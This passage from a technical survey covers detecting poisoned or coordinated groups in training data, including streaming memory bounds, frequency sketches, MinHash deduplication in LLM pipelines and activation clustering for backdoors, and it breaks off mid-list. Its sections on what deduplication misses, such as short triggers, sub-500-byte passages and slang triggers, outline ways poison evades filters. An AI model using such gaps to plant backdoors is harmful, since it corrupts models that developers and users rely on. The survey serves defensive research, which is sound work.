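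Donoho and Jin met this problem in gene data, where the theoretical background did not match the observed one, so they rescaled the scores using the scores' observed average and spread. On a leukaemia dataset of 3,571 genes, higher criticism then gave a p-value of about 1 in 20,000 against a normal background, but about 1 in 100 against a background built by shuffling the data 1,000 times. There was still evidence of a signal with the shuffled background, but it was much weaker than with the normal one.

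Another option, used by some disease surveillance systems, is comparison with past records. With T past records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1). A score of 5.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 53 million, so a searcher would need more than 50 million past records known to be clean. Arias-Castro and Wang's *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) does not require a known background. It assumes only that the background is symmetric, so the low scores indicate how many high ones to expect. There is no particular reason to expect suspicion scores for text to be symmetric.

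Dependence between documents similarly makes a group harder to detect. Web pages are often copied, and copies get nearly the same score. If every document came in ten copies, the expected number of clean scores above 5.5 would still be 19, but they would come in clumps of ten, and the standard deviation of the count would be about 14 instead of 4. The 17 extra scores from a group with a shift of 4 would no longer stand out. Removing duplicates first restores much of the lost power. Donoho and Jin also describe versions of higher criticism that exploit correlations between items, but these need a good estimate of those correlations.

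The planted clique is even further from real data. Wein remarks that it became popular largely because of its connections to other problems, and that sparse PCA, a model in which a few unknown features vary together, captures real difficulties better. Sparse PCA also has a hard range. With 10,000 features, about as many samples and 100 features in the hidden set, and ignoring constant factors, exhaustive search succeeds when the shared variation is about a tenth of the background variation, while known efficient methods need the two to be about equal.

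Real links also differ from coin flips. Families, offices and universities form large innocent cliques, which raises the size at which a group becomes suspicious. But a searcher can choose which links to use, and rare ones make the problem much easier. Feige and Grinberg point out that when the probability of a link shrinks as a fixed power of n, chance cliques stay tiny and an efficient algorithm finds the largest clique, whatever the size of the planted one. If each pair among a billion accounts independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing some feature, the expected number of chance cliques of seven accounts is about 0.0002. Seven accounts that all share the feature with each other would then be worth investigating, unless they belong to the same household.

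## How much memory and how many passes does detection need?

The limits on group size so far assume that the searcher has access to all the data. An algorithm with only s bits of memory cannot compare a new item with one it no longer stores. Theorists know the effect of limited memory most exactly for the needle problem, in which the hidden group is a single value that recurs among items that almost never repeat.

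### Finding one repeated value

If each item has a small probability p of being the needle, a stream of n items holds about k = pn needles. To detect them, an algorithm that stores only the previous item needs k to be about √n, while one that stores the whole stream needs only two or three needles.

A sliding window covers the cases in between. The algorithm keeps the last w items, compares each new item with all of them, and reports a needle when it finds a match. Any two positions both hold the needle with probability p². The stream has about nw pairs of positions close enough to compare, so the expected number of needle matches is p²nw. It reaches 1 when

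w = 1/(p²n) = n/k²

For 250 needles in a billion items, w is 16,000. The chance of at least one match is about 63%, and a window three times as long raises it to 95%. A window this short can work even though the needles are on average 4 million items apart, because they form about 31,000 pairs and the algorithm needs only one close pair.

The values must be long enough that background items don't match by accident. The algorithm makes about 16 trillion comparisons, so 60-bit values, which have about 10^18 possibilities, are ample. The window then takes 16,000 × 60 bits, or about 120 kilobytes.

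### The lower bound

How much better could a cleverer algorithm do? Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *A New Information Complexity Measure for Multi-pass Streaming with Applications*, proved that any algorithm that reliably solves the needle problem must satisfy

P × s × p² × n ≥ a constant

as long as the range of possible values is at least 100 times the length of the stream. Since pn = k, the memory s must be at least a constant times n/(Pk²). This is the window length again, now counted in bits instead of stored values. The proof doesn't supply a value for the constant, so the table sets it to 1 and assumes a single pass over a billion items.

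| Needles in the stream | Lower bound on memory | Memory for a window of 60-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 160 bits | 9,600 bits |
| 250 | 16,000 bits | 960,000 bits |
| 25 | 1.6 million bits | 96 million bits |

In a stream of fixed length, detecting a group ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much memory. If the needles keep a fixed share of the stream, a longer stream reduces the memory needed, because p stays the same while n rises. If their number stays fixed, as it roughly does for the simple backdoors of Souly and colleagues, a tenfold larger corpus raises the lower bound tenfold. For 250 needles in 10 billion items, the bound is 160,000 bits.

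The bound took sixteen years to prove. Lovett and Zhang recount its history in *Streaming Lower Bounds and Asymmetric Set-Disjointness*. Andoni and colleagues proved a weaker bound of n/k^2.5 in 2008, or about 1,000 bits for 250 needles in a billion items. Guha and a co-author claimed the full result in 2009, but others later found an error in the proof. Crouch and colleagues explicitly conjectured it in 2016. Lovett and Zhang proved it in 2023 up to a factor of log n, for ranges of at least about n² values, and their proof also covers several passes.

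They cut the stream into intervals, put one needle in each, and treated the intervals as players who send each other messages. Randomly placed needles are unevenly spaced, so the intervals had to have very different lengths, and matching them to the random spacing added the extra log n. Braverman and colleagues removed the log n with a different argument, based on counting information.

### Why the memory must be that large

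A memory of s bits can hold at most s bits of information about everything the algorithm has read. Braverman and colleagues define a measure that adds up how much information the memory at each moment holds about every other item in the stream, over all n moments and all P passes. They show that the total is at most 2Psn.

They then show that solving the needle problem requires a total of at least a constant times 1/p². Suppose the algorithm has a list of suspicious positions. Each position is on the list with probability 2p, and each listed position holds the needle with probability one half. Even with this help, the algorithm must carry a constant amount of information in its memory from earlier listed positions to a later one, or it could not notice a repeat.

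The real algorithm has no such list, so it must carry enough information for most of the lists that chance could have produced. A given pair of positions appears on the same list with probability 4p², so carrying a constant amount of information for a typical list requires a total of about 1/p² over all pairs. This total can't exceed the 2Psn that the memory can hold, and rearranging gives the bound.

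### An algorithm that matches the bound

The window uses 60 bits for every item it remembers. Braverman and colleagues also give a one-pass algorithm that removes this factor. It divides the possible values into n/k² blocks, or 16,000 for 250 needles in a billion items. Each block receives about k² (62,500) background items, and one block also receives the 250 needles.

Counting the items in each block would not find the needle, since 62,500 random arrivals fluctuate by about 250 anyway. The algorithm instead searches each block for a value that keeps coming back:

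1. It cuts the stream into stretches of about n/k items (4 million here), so that each stretch contains about one needle.
2. In each stretch it picks a small random set of the block's values, so small that only a few items per stretch belong to it. It starts a few counters for these values, and each counter covers many of them.
3. After each later stretch it drops any counter that has grown too slowly to be counting a value that returns about once per stretch.

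If a counter isn't tracking the needle, its chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of stretches. A counter that is tracking the needle has a constant chance of surviving to the end. The random set in any one stretch will probably miss the needle, but there are about k stretches, so one of them is reasonably likely to include it. Storing short tallies instead of full values saves memory, and the total is a constant number of bits per block.

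Braverman and colleagues prove this for k up to about √(n/log³ n), which is around 190 for a billion items if the logarithm is to base 2. Twenty-five needles is well within that range, so detecting them requires 1.6 million bits (200 kilobytes) of memory, up to a constant factor. A count of 250 is near the limit.

The needle bound also sets a minimum memory for sketches that measure how unevenly a stream is spread over its values. One such measure, the third frequency moment, counts how many times each value appears and adds up the cubes of those counts. For a billion items that never repeat, it is a billion, and 1,000 needles would add another billion. An algorithm that estimates the moment to within 10% can therefore detect 1,000 needles, so it needs at least about n/k² bits, which is 1,000 bits here. Before 2024 it was an open question whether such estimates might take less memory when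 items arrive in random order than when they arrive in the worst possible order. Braverman and colleagues showed that, for third and higher moments, both cases need the same memory up to a constant factor.

All of these amounts fit easily in a modern computer's memory. A server could hold all billion values at 60 bits each in 7.5 gigabytes, so memory rarely stops a developer from finding an exact repeat in a stored corpus. Memory matters more for equipment that monitors fast network traffic, or for a service that runs a separate search for each of millions of customers.

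The assumption that background values almost never repeat is a bigger obstacle, because ordinary phrases repeat constantly in web text and would fill a window with harmless matches. The searcher then has to estimate how often each value appears, which practical sketches are designed to do.

### Groups that share a combination of features

A needle's copies are identical, so one match exposes the group. But members of a real group may share only a few of their many features, such as a handful of devices or a cluster of claims. Garg and colleagues proved a general lower bound for this kind of group.

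Their model is the table of n rows described earlier, in which k randomly chosen rows may depart from the background in some columns. They divide its d columns into blocks of t columns each. When there is a group, chance picks one block and a hidden pattern, such as which columns in the block the members share. The k rows follow a distribution that depends on the pattern, but only in that block. To tell whether there is a group, an algorithm needs memory of at least a constant times

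nd / (P c k² t)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **n** is the number of rows, and **k** is the number that belong to the group.
- **d/t** is the number of blocks in which the group could be hiding.
- **P** is the number of passes.
- **c** measures how well a single member blends into the background. To compute it, average the members' distribution over all the patterns that chance could have picked. Then c is the largest factor by which any possible row is more likely under this average than under the background.

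When c is close to 1, a searcher who doesn't know the pattern can learn almost nothing from a single member. When c is large, some rows are suspicious by themselves, and the bound becomes weak.

The needle problem with exactly k needles is the simplest case. There is one block, so d = t. A randomly chosen needle looks like any other random value, so c = 1, and the formula reduces to n/(Pk²).

### How the general proof works

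The proof begins with an easier task and then hides one thing at a time. Suppose k people each hold one row, know which block to look at, and write messages on a shared board to decide whether their rows have a common pattern. None can decide alone, because a single row from the group looks much like the background on average. Garg and colleagues show that the messages must reveal at least a constant times 1/c bits about the rows.

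This step was the main technical difficulty. An earlier theorem of this type assumed that the rows are independent when the group is present, but the rows of members who share a hidden pattern are not. Garg and colleagues hold the pattern fixed, which makes the rows independent, and then average over patterns.

They also measure the information when the rows are pure background, so that they can add it up over parts of the table that contain no group. This is easy to get wrong, because someone who already knew the pattern could check one row for it and write down "yes" or "no". On background data the answer would almost always be "no", so the message would reveal almost nothing.

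The next step of the proof assumes that the algorithm doesn't know which of the d/t blocks contains the group. It must then be ready for all of them, so the information it must carry rises to d/(ct). The last step assumes that it doesn't know the group's rows either. A given pair of rows falls inside a random group with probability about k²/n², so the same reasoning as for the needle raises the total to n²d/(ck²t). This total can't exceed the roughly 2Psn bits that an algorithm with s bits of memory can carry over P passes, and dividing by n gives the general bound.

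### A hundred accounts with a hundred common features

A table might have a million accounts and a million yes-or-no features, with every entry set by a coin flip except that k accounts all have a "yes" for the same k features. Theorists call this block of yeses a planted biclique, the two-sided version of the planted clique.

To apply the general bound, Garg and colleagues set the block width t to about 2k². Within its block, a member has about k/2 more yeses than an ordinary row, while the number of yeses from coin flips in t columns fluctuates by √t/2. In a narrow block, the extra yeses would make the member easy to identify and c large. With t at about 2k², a member's total looks like an ordinary row's, and c is a constant once they set aside the rare rows with unusual totals. For a table with n rows and n columns, the bound becomes n²/(2Pk⁴).

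With n = 10^6 and k = 100, one pass therefore needs at least about 5,000 bits. The proof also divides by a logarithm, which would lower this to about 125 bits, and it has another unknown constant, so the bound is most useful for showing how memory grows as the group shrinks. When k is close to log n, the smallest size at which a biclique stands out from chance, the required memory is close to n², and the algorithm must keep nearly the entire table.

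The best known one-pass method uses far more memory than the lower bound. It needs about n²/k² bits, or 10^8 here, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors are substantial at this size. A simple version keeps a random share of the rows and columns and searches the stored part by brute force. Tables of this size contain bicliques of about 30 by 30 by chance, so the sample must include about 35 of the group's 100 rows and 35 of its 100 columns for the group to stand out. The algorithm would then store about an eighth of the table, or 10^11 bits, and the search would take an infeasible amount of computing. Garg and colleagues say there is room to raise their lower bound by a factor of about k².

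An algorithm can easily detect large groups with almost no memory by counting all the yeses in the table, which takes a single counter of about 40 bits. The total normally fluctuates by 500,000, and a biclique adds k²/2. Garg and colleagues give √(n log n), or about 4,500 here, as the size at which counting works, and a biclique that large adds about 10 million. A normal-curve calculation suggests that counting also works for somewhat smaller groups, since k = 2,000 adds four times the usual fluctuation. With k = 100 the excess is only 5,000, a hundredth of the fluctuation.

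As noted earlier, no known efficient algorithm finds a planted clique smaller than √n. The claim that none exists is a conjecture, but the memory bound is proven. For algorithms that read the table row by row with limited memory, the only kind it covers, the bound holds even with unlimited computing time between rows. Garg and colleagues also prove a higher bound for a version in which an adversary edits the background.

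### Small dense groups

A coordinated group may be a set of accounts with unusually many links among them, even if they don't form a complete biclique. A natural way to look for such a group is to find the densest part of the network, meaning the part with the most links per account.

With n accounts and no limit on the size of the dense part, a known algorithm gets within a constant factor of the highest density using about n bits of memory and about log n passes. Garg and colleagues prove that a size limit makes the problem harder. If an algorithm may consider only sets of at most β accounts, estimating the highest density among them to within a factor α in P passes requires memory of at least about n²/(Pα⁴β), ignoring logarithms. This bound is for the setting where each account arrives with its links to earlier accounts, in the worst possible order.

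The proof turns a planted biclique into a network. A low-memory algorithm that could estimate the density of small sets could also detect the biclique, which the earlier theorem rules out. The result shows how memory must grow, but it gives no usable figure for a real service. The proof needs a biclique of about 1,200α log n rows, and with constants that large, the lower bound on memory falls below one bit for a network of a billion accounts.

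### Trading memory for data

A live log keeps growing, so a searcher with little memory can wait for more data. In the sparse-mean problem, each row is a list of d normally distributed measurements. With probability q, a row belongs to the hidden group, whose members all have the same ℓ columns shifted up by h standard deviations. The searcher doesn't know which columns are shifted.

The cheapest detector adds up every measurement in every row and keeps only the running total. After n rows, the group has raised the total by hℓqn, and chance moves it by about √(nd). The two are equal when

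n = d / (hℓq)²

Suppose one row in 1,000 belongs to a group whose values are shifted by one standard deviation in 10 of 10,000 columns. After 100 million rows, the shift in the total over all rows and columns equals the total's usual fluctuation. After 900 million rows, the shift is three times the fluctuation.

An algorithm with unlimited memory needs only about 1/(h²q) rows, which is 1,000 here, times a logarithmic factor. It can store a random tenth of the columns, which will still include some of the shifted ones, and test every small set of rows for a raised average. This requires storing only about a million numbers, before logarithmic factors, but testing an enormous number of sets.

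The two methods respond differently as the group gets rarer:

| Share of rows in the group | Rows needed with a running total | Rows needed with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 billion | about 10,000 |

With little memory, the number of rows needed grows as 1/q², because the excess in the total must be larger than the noise from all the rows. With unlimited memory, it grows only as 1/q, because the searcher needs only enough members to compare with one another. The last column leaves out the logarithmic factor.

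Garg and colleagues prove that the first kind of growth is unavoidable for algorithms with little memory. If an algorithm doesn't know the exact number of shifted columns, s × n must be at least about d^0.99/(P(hℓq)²). The running total is therefore close to the best possible with little memory. The needle problem has the same trade-off, since an algorithm needs about 1/p² items if it remembers only one and about 1/p if it remembers them all.

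The gap also appears when the hidden structure is not rare. In sparse PCA, every row carries it, in the form of a few columns that vary together. Garg and colleagues show that s × n must be at least about d^0.99/(Pℓ) when the shared variation is a small constant fraction of the background. With a million columns and 100 hidden ones, an algorithm with very little memory needs on the order of 10,000 rows, while about 100 are enough with unlimited memory, ignoring logarithms. This is the first such trade-off for this standard version of sparse PCA, but no known method with so little memory reaches the bound unless the hidden columns are next to each other.

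### What extra passes are worth

In all of these bounds, memory and passes appear as a product, so ten passes can lower the memory requirement at most tenfold. This is because each pass lets the algorithm carry another s bits at each of the n moments, so the total it carries grows in proportion to P, while the total it needs stays the same.

An algorithm for the needle problem can achieve this full saving. It randomly divides the possible values into ten parts and keeps only one part's values in its window on each pass. The window still spans 16,000 positions of the stream but holds only about 1,600 values. All copies of the needle have the same value, so they fall in the same part and a single pass covers them all. For a billion items, this reduces the window from 120 kilobytes to 12 but requires reading the data nine more times, which is rarely worthwhile for a stored corpus.

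An algorithm with very little memory needs many passes. The biclique formula implies that an algorithm with 100 bits would need at least 50 passes to detect 100 accounts that share 100 features in the million-by-million table. More generally, Garg and colleagues show that if memory grows only as a power of log n, the number of passes must grow as a power of n for any biclique much smaller than √n.

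For a long time, proofs could not rule out that a few extra passes would save an unusual amount of memory on some problem, even a simple one. In the coin problem, for example, the algorithm reads n fair coin flips and must say which side came up more often. Keeping a count takes about 30 bits for a billion flips. Earlier work had proved that one pass requires memory proportional to log n, but for two or more passes nobody had proved more than a constant lower bound. Braverman and colleagues proved that P passes need at least a constant times (log n)/P bits.

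In the problems studied so far, rereading old data also helps no more than reading the same amount of new data. *Multi-Pass Streaming Lower Bounds for Uniformity Testing* (Li and Lyu, 2025) considers how to tell whether all 2m possible values in a stream are equally likely, or whether they come in pairs in which one value is slightly more common than the other, by a relative amount set by ε. It proves that a tester making P passes over n items with memory s needs P × s × n to be at least about m/ε², ignoring logarithms. A simple one-pass tester meets this limit with very little memory and about m/ε² items. Li and Lyu say that their bound suggests that P × n fresh items are at least as useful as P passes over n items.

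The needle bound has the same property when the needle's share p is fixed, because P and n appear only as a product. By this bound, a company whose logs contain a constant share of coordinated requests gains no more from reading one day's log ten times than from reading ten days of logs once. The developer of a fixed corpus doesn't have that choice, because new documents may not contain any more members of the group.

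Once the first pass has found a repeated value, a second pass can also recover the group by collecting every item that contains that value. This needs extra memory only for the value and the list of members. The bounds above concern detection, so they don't count this benefit.

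## How do streaming algorithms find repeated or near-identical items?

Standard tools can estimate how often each value in a stream occurs and match items that differ in only a few words. Language model developers already search their training data for near-duplicates, mainly to avoid training on the same text many times.

### Counting frequent values

The Misra–Gries algorithm, which Jayadev Misra and David Gries published in 1982, finds frequent values with a fixed number of counters, c. Each counter holds one value and a tally. When an item arrives, the algorithm takes one of three steps:

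1. If the item's value already has a counter, it adds 1 to the tally.
2. If the value has no counter but one is free, it gives that counter to the value with a tally of 1.
3. If no counter is free, it subtracts 1 from every tally and frees the counters that reach zero.

With c counters, each round of subtraction cancels c + 1 items, one from each counter plus the item that has just arrived. A stream of n items can therefore have at most n/(c + 1) rounds, and any value that occurs more often than that still has a counter at the end. Catching a value that occurs 250 times in a billion items takes about 4 million counters, or 48 megabytes at 12 bytes each. Many of the values left at the end will be rare ones that arrived late, so a second pass counts them all exactly.

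A sketch saves space by keeping tallies without storing the values. The Count-Min sketch is a table with several rows of w buckets. In each row, a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters values as if at random, assigns every value to a bucket. When an item arrives, the algorithm adds 1 to its bucket in every row. To estimate how often a value occurred, it takes the smallest tally among that value's buckets, because other values in the same bucket can only raise a tally. After n items, the average bucket in a row holds a tally of n/w, so with a billion items each row needs 4 million buckets to bring the typical overcount down to 250.

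Charikar and colleagues introduced Count-Sketch in 2002, and *Differentially Private Linear Sketches* (2022) sets out its steps:

1. In each row, one hash function picks a bucket for the value and another picks a sign, +1 or −1. Both stay the same for that value throughout the stream.
2. When the value arrives, the algorithm adds its sign to its bucket in every row.
3. To estimate the value's count, the algorithm multiplies each of its bucket totals by its sign and takes the median over the rows.

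Copies of one value always push a bucket in the same direction, while the other values in the bucket mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √(F2/w). Here F2, the second frequency moment, is the sum of the squares of the values' counts. *Algorithms for Big Data* (2017) describes this as the main difference between Count-Sketch and Count-Min, whose error depends on the total number of items instead.

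The noise equals the group's size k when each row has w = F2/k² buckets. In a billion items with no natural repeats, F2 is a billion, so a group of 250 needs 16,000 buckets per row, the same number as the window length in the needle problem. A usable sketch needs more buckets to reduce the noise. With 256,000 per row, the noise falls to about 62, a quarter of the group's count. With 15 such rows, a normal-curve calculation predicts that fewer than one of the billion innocent values will have an estimate above 125. The table then has 3.8 million counters and takes about 15 megabytes. The guarantee proven in *How to Catch L_2-Heavy-Hitters on Sliding Windows* (2010) would require about 4 million buckets per row.

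For a group of 250 copies, Count-Sketch needs about as many counters as Misra–Gries. For larger groups it needs fewer counters than Misra–Gries, because its requirement falls with the square of the group size k. For 2,500 copies, the same design needs about 38,000 counters, while Misra–Gries needs 400,000.

Other algorithms can't use much less memory on every stream. Braverman and colleagues, who proved the needle bound on memory for finding a single repeated value, also proved that an algorithm making P passes needs at least about (F2/k²) × log n / P bits to find frequent values. This result applies to streams where items can be deleted as well as added, and only while F2/k² is below a small power of n. *New Algorithms for Heavy Hitters in Data Streams* (2016) describes an improved version of Count-Sketch that saves part of the logarithmic factor when items are only added.

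### What natural repetition does to the sketch

If one boilerplate line, such as a cookie notice, accounts for ten million of the billion items, its squared count is 10^14. F2 then grows 100,000-fold, and F2/k² rises from 16,000 to 1.6 billion counters, more than the number of items.

The formula is far too pessimistic for a single line, which falls into one bucket per row and spoils the estimate only for values that share that bucket. The median discards the spoiled rows. Many moderately common lines together can make the estimates inaccurate. If 200,000 different lines each occur 1,000 times, more than half of the 256,000 buckets in every row contain at least one of them, and the median no longer helps. Restoring the earlier accuracy takes about 4 million buckets per row, which increases memory use from 15 to 240 megabytes.

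Removing the common lines first takes much less memory. The searcher runs Misra–Gries with 2 million counters (24 megabytes) in a first pass. Its tallies are too low by at most 500, so every line that occurs at least 1,000 times ends with a tally of 500 or more. A line that occurs only 250 times can't reach 500, so the searcher can skip every line with a tally of 500 or more in the second pass without losing the group. The list of skipped lines is worth keeping, because a larger poisoned group of exact copies would be on it.

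Misra–Gries with 4 million counters would also find the 250 copies directly, because the number of counters it needs depends on n and not on how often other lines repeat. Count-Sketch can subtract as well as add, so a searcher can add every line of this month's crawl and subtract every line of last month's. A cookie notice that occurs ten million times in both nearly cancels out, and the largest remaining totals belong to lines that have become more or less common. If the counts varied only by chance, F2 for the difference would be about 2 billion, so twice the buckets would be enough. Real web pages change more than that, and a news event will look much like a campaign.

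Removing common lines solves the memory problem but leaves the innocent lines that repeat a few hundred times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition is left in a web corpus after near-identical documents have gone:

| How often a line occurs | Share of the text |
|---|---|
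| Once | 54.2% |
| 2 to 4 times | 21.8% |
| 5 to 20 times | 12.9% |
| More than 20 times | 11.1% |

In samples the team inspected by hand, the most repeated lines were mostly page templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements. A poisoned line with 250 copies falls in the last row of the table, among these.

### Matching documents that are almost the same

Two copies of a page that differ only in a date have different hashes, so a counter counts them as separate items. The same problem affects logs. On 13,197 real chat prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports duplicate rates of 5.81% with exact matching and 31.32% with a near-duplicate search.

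That search used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which *SEDD* (2025) calls the de facto standard for language model data. The method first breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Two documents with 1,000 shingles each and 800 in common have 1,200 distinct shingles between them, so s is 0.67.

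Comparing every pair in a billion documents would take about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. MinHash first shrinks each document to a short signature by applying several hash functions to all its shingles and keeping the smallest result from each. For any one hash function, the shingle with the smallest result across two documents is equally likely to be any of their distinct shingles. The two documents' minimums agree exactly when both contain that shingle, so the chance of agreement is s, the fraction of their distinct shingles that appear in both. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) calculates that with 64 hash functions, the share of agreeing positions estimates a similarity of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.0625.

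Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It cuts the signature into b bands of r values each and compares two documents only if all r values agree in at least one band. One band agrees completely with probability s^r, so the chance that a pair becomes a candidate is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The curve rises steeply around s = (1/b)^(1/r). A larger r makes accidental matches rarer, and a larger b gives true matches more chances to be detected. The table shows three settings in use. Its last column assumes that unrelated documents share 1% of their shingles.

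| Bands × values per band | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 | Accidental candidate pairs in a billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 | 64% | 99% | 99.98% | almost 100% | 80 billion |
| 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | 99.96% | 700 |
| 26 × 11 | 1.3% | 41% | 90% | 99.99% | almost none |

*SomaliWeb v1* used the first setting on about a million documents. At that scale it produces few accidental pairs, but it would be unworkable on a billion documents. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used the second setting. The third comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the open models trained on the Dolma 3 corpus.

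A developer who wants to catch 90% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 might choose 26 bands of 11 hash values. Such a pair agrees on a given band with probability 0.8^11, or 8.6%. The chance that it agrees on none of b bands is 0.914^b, which first drops below 10% at b = 26. Catching looser copies takes many more hash values. With 8 hash values per band, catching 90% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5 takes 588 bands, or about 4,700 hash values per document instead of 112.

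### How developers deduplicate a corpus

Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Their filters for length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion, and three rounds of deduplication followed:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| After filtering | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.7 billion |
| After MinHash | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

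Exact copies are handled first because they are the easiest to find. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a three-pass method that uses disk space to keep memory use low. The first pass computes a 128-bit fingerprint of each document and writes the fingerprint to one of many files, chosen by the fingerprint's value. Identical texts have fingerprints in the same file, so the second pass can process one file at a time and mark the earliest copy of each text. The third pass writes out the marked documents.

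For the near-duplicates, the Olmo team split the documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each. Within a shard, they linked documents that matched in any band, checked their actual similarities and kept only the most recently crawled member of each cluster. The last round used suffix arrays, which sort every position in a text by the characters that follow it, so that repeated passages end up next to each other. The team ran this on 56 shards and cut passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred more than once in a shard.

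The filtering cost Olmo's developers about $11,300 in rented computers, not including deduplication. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a deduplication system that the AI company Zyphra has run on more than 30 billion documents. The system deduplicated 2.5 billion documents from start to finish in about five hours on eight machines. It keeps the hashed bands in sorted files on disk, at 128 bytes per document, while a standard in-memory index needed about 6,500. For a billion documents, that is 128 gigabytes of disk against 6.5 terabytes of memory.

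*LSHBloom* (2024) saves memory differently, by giving each band a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits in which a lookup always finds a stored key but sometimes wrongly matches a new one. In Zyphra's tests, false matches increased once the corpus outgrew the planned size. Each false match deletes a unique document, which matters little to a developer with billions of documents.

### What deduplication catches by accident

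Deduplication removes a lot of low-effort poison and copied spam without anyone looking for it. If an attacker posts the same document 250 times, exact matching leaves one copy. If the copies differ slightly, MinHash does nearly as well. If 250 near-identical documents were spread at random over Olmo's 32 shards, each shard would receive about eight and keep at most one. That would leave at most 32 documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues.

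Copied passages are harder to find when the pages around them differ. One method splits the data into shards and deletes every copy of a passage that occurs more than once in the same shard. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for how many copies this misses. If C copies are spread at random over N shards, the expected share that survives is (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). With Olmo's 56 shards, about 3 of 250 copies would survive, compared with 8 or 9 of 10 copies. The passages must also be at least 500 bytes long. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 225 bytes, so this step would ignore comments of that length even if they were all identical.

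Wang and colleagues propose counting shorter pieces of text. Their method cuts documents at line breaks and sentence ends, replaces numbers with a placeholder, and counts each piece across the whole corpus, so a template with changing dates or prices counts as one repeated piece. Their rule for how many copies to keep would reduce a 225-character passage that occurs 250 times to about one copy.

However, these tools are meant to improve the model, which can conflict with catching small groups. Wang and colleagues trained models on differently treated versions of the same web corpus. The average benchmark score was 52.14 with one copy of every repeated piece and 52.90 with more copies of short and moderately rare ones. The gap is small, but it gives developers a reason to leave modest repetition alone.

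Some pipelines amplify repeated text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese corpus, keeps one document from each near-duplicate cluster and gives it a weight that grows with the size of the cluster, so that training can repeat it. It caps the weights of very large clusters because they are likely to be spam or boilerplate. A campaign of copied text would still gain weight from its copies if its cluster were below the cap.

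Cluster size is still useful evidence if each source has its own baseline. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) applied one deduplication recipe to Armenian and Russian news from the same crawler. The recipe removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents and 0.9% of the Russian ones, so a cluster size that is routine in one collection could be suspicious in the other.

### What deduplication misses

All of these methods compare wording. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues have only the trigger string in common, followed by random tokens that differ in each document. If the trigger is shorter than a shingle, two such documents may not share a single shingle, so their similarity is near zero. Wang and colleagues' method would not remove the trigger either, because it keeps runs of repeated text shorter than 100 characters. It also can't match a phrase inside a longer, unique sentence.

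For the same reason, wording-based searches cannot find groups that share only a meaning or a purpose. Two reviews can favour the same aircraft maker without sharing a five-word run. Hu and colleagues note that poison written as ordinary prose leaves little signal for filters that look for known signatures or anomalies. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a trigger that consists of writing in Gen-Z slang, so a phrase counter has no specific phrase to count. Yang and colleagues present their wording-based search as a complement to methods that compare meaning.

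The standard settings discard usable evidence of some groups whose documents are only moderately similar. Suppose any two of 250 documents share half their shingles. Each pair has only a 1.3% chance of becoming a candidate under Olmo's settings, but the group contains 31,125 pairs, so about 390 should become candidates. The next step removes them because their similarity is below 0.8. To find such groups, a searcher could keep these weak matches and look for documents that have several.

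### Searching for a rare phrase directly

Counting phrases instead of documents can find a trigger phrase repeated across otherwise different documents, but it makes the stream much longer. A billion documents of 1,000 words contain about a trillion three-word phrases, and Misra–Gries needs 4 billion counters to catch one that occurs 250 times. The counters take up 48 gigabytes, which a large server can hold.

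The harder part is deciding which repeated phrases to investigate. At the repetition rate that Wang and colleagues measured, about 110 billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus belong to lines that occur more than 20 times. If those lines averaged 20 tokens and 250 copies, there would be 22 million distinct lines, one of which might be poison. Counting the websites on which a phrase appears, instead of the pages, would remove templates that belong to a single site but leave cookie notices, licences and famous quotations. The two-step search described earlier, which counts phrases only in documents that another detector has flagged, could cut the list much further.

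*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead tests candidate phrases on the trained model. It takes them from the five-word phrases in the Google Books Ngram Corpus, which lists phrases that occur at least 40 times in a collection of about 4% of all books ever published. This avoids flagging innocent repeats in the training data, because the test is whether a phrase changes the model's behaviour. But an attacker would choose an invented string to keep ordinary users from triggering the backdoor by accident, and a list of common book phrases is unlikely to contain it.

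## Can poisoned examples be separated by how a model represents them?

A model trained on two poisoned documents may represent them similarly even if they share no phrase. The model turns each item into a representation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its output from that vector, so a trigger that changes the output must also change the vector. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed three methods that look for this change. They built the methods for classifiers, mostly of images, where an attacker typically adds a trigger to pictures of one class and labels them as another.

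### Activation clustering

A poisoned classifier can give clean and poisoned items the same label for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested a classifier of road signs that recognised real speed limit signs by their appearance, but also called a stop sign a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it. Their method looks for the difference inside the network:

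1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training item through it and keep the activations (output values) of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the items by label, and compress each item's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each label's items into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the total squared distance from the items to their nearest centre is as small as possible.
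5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

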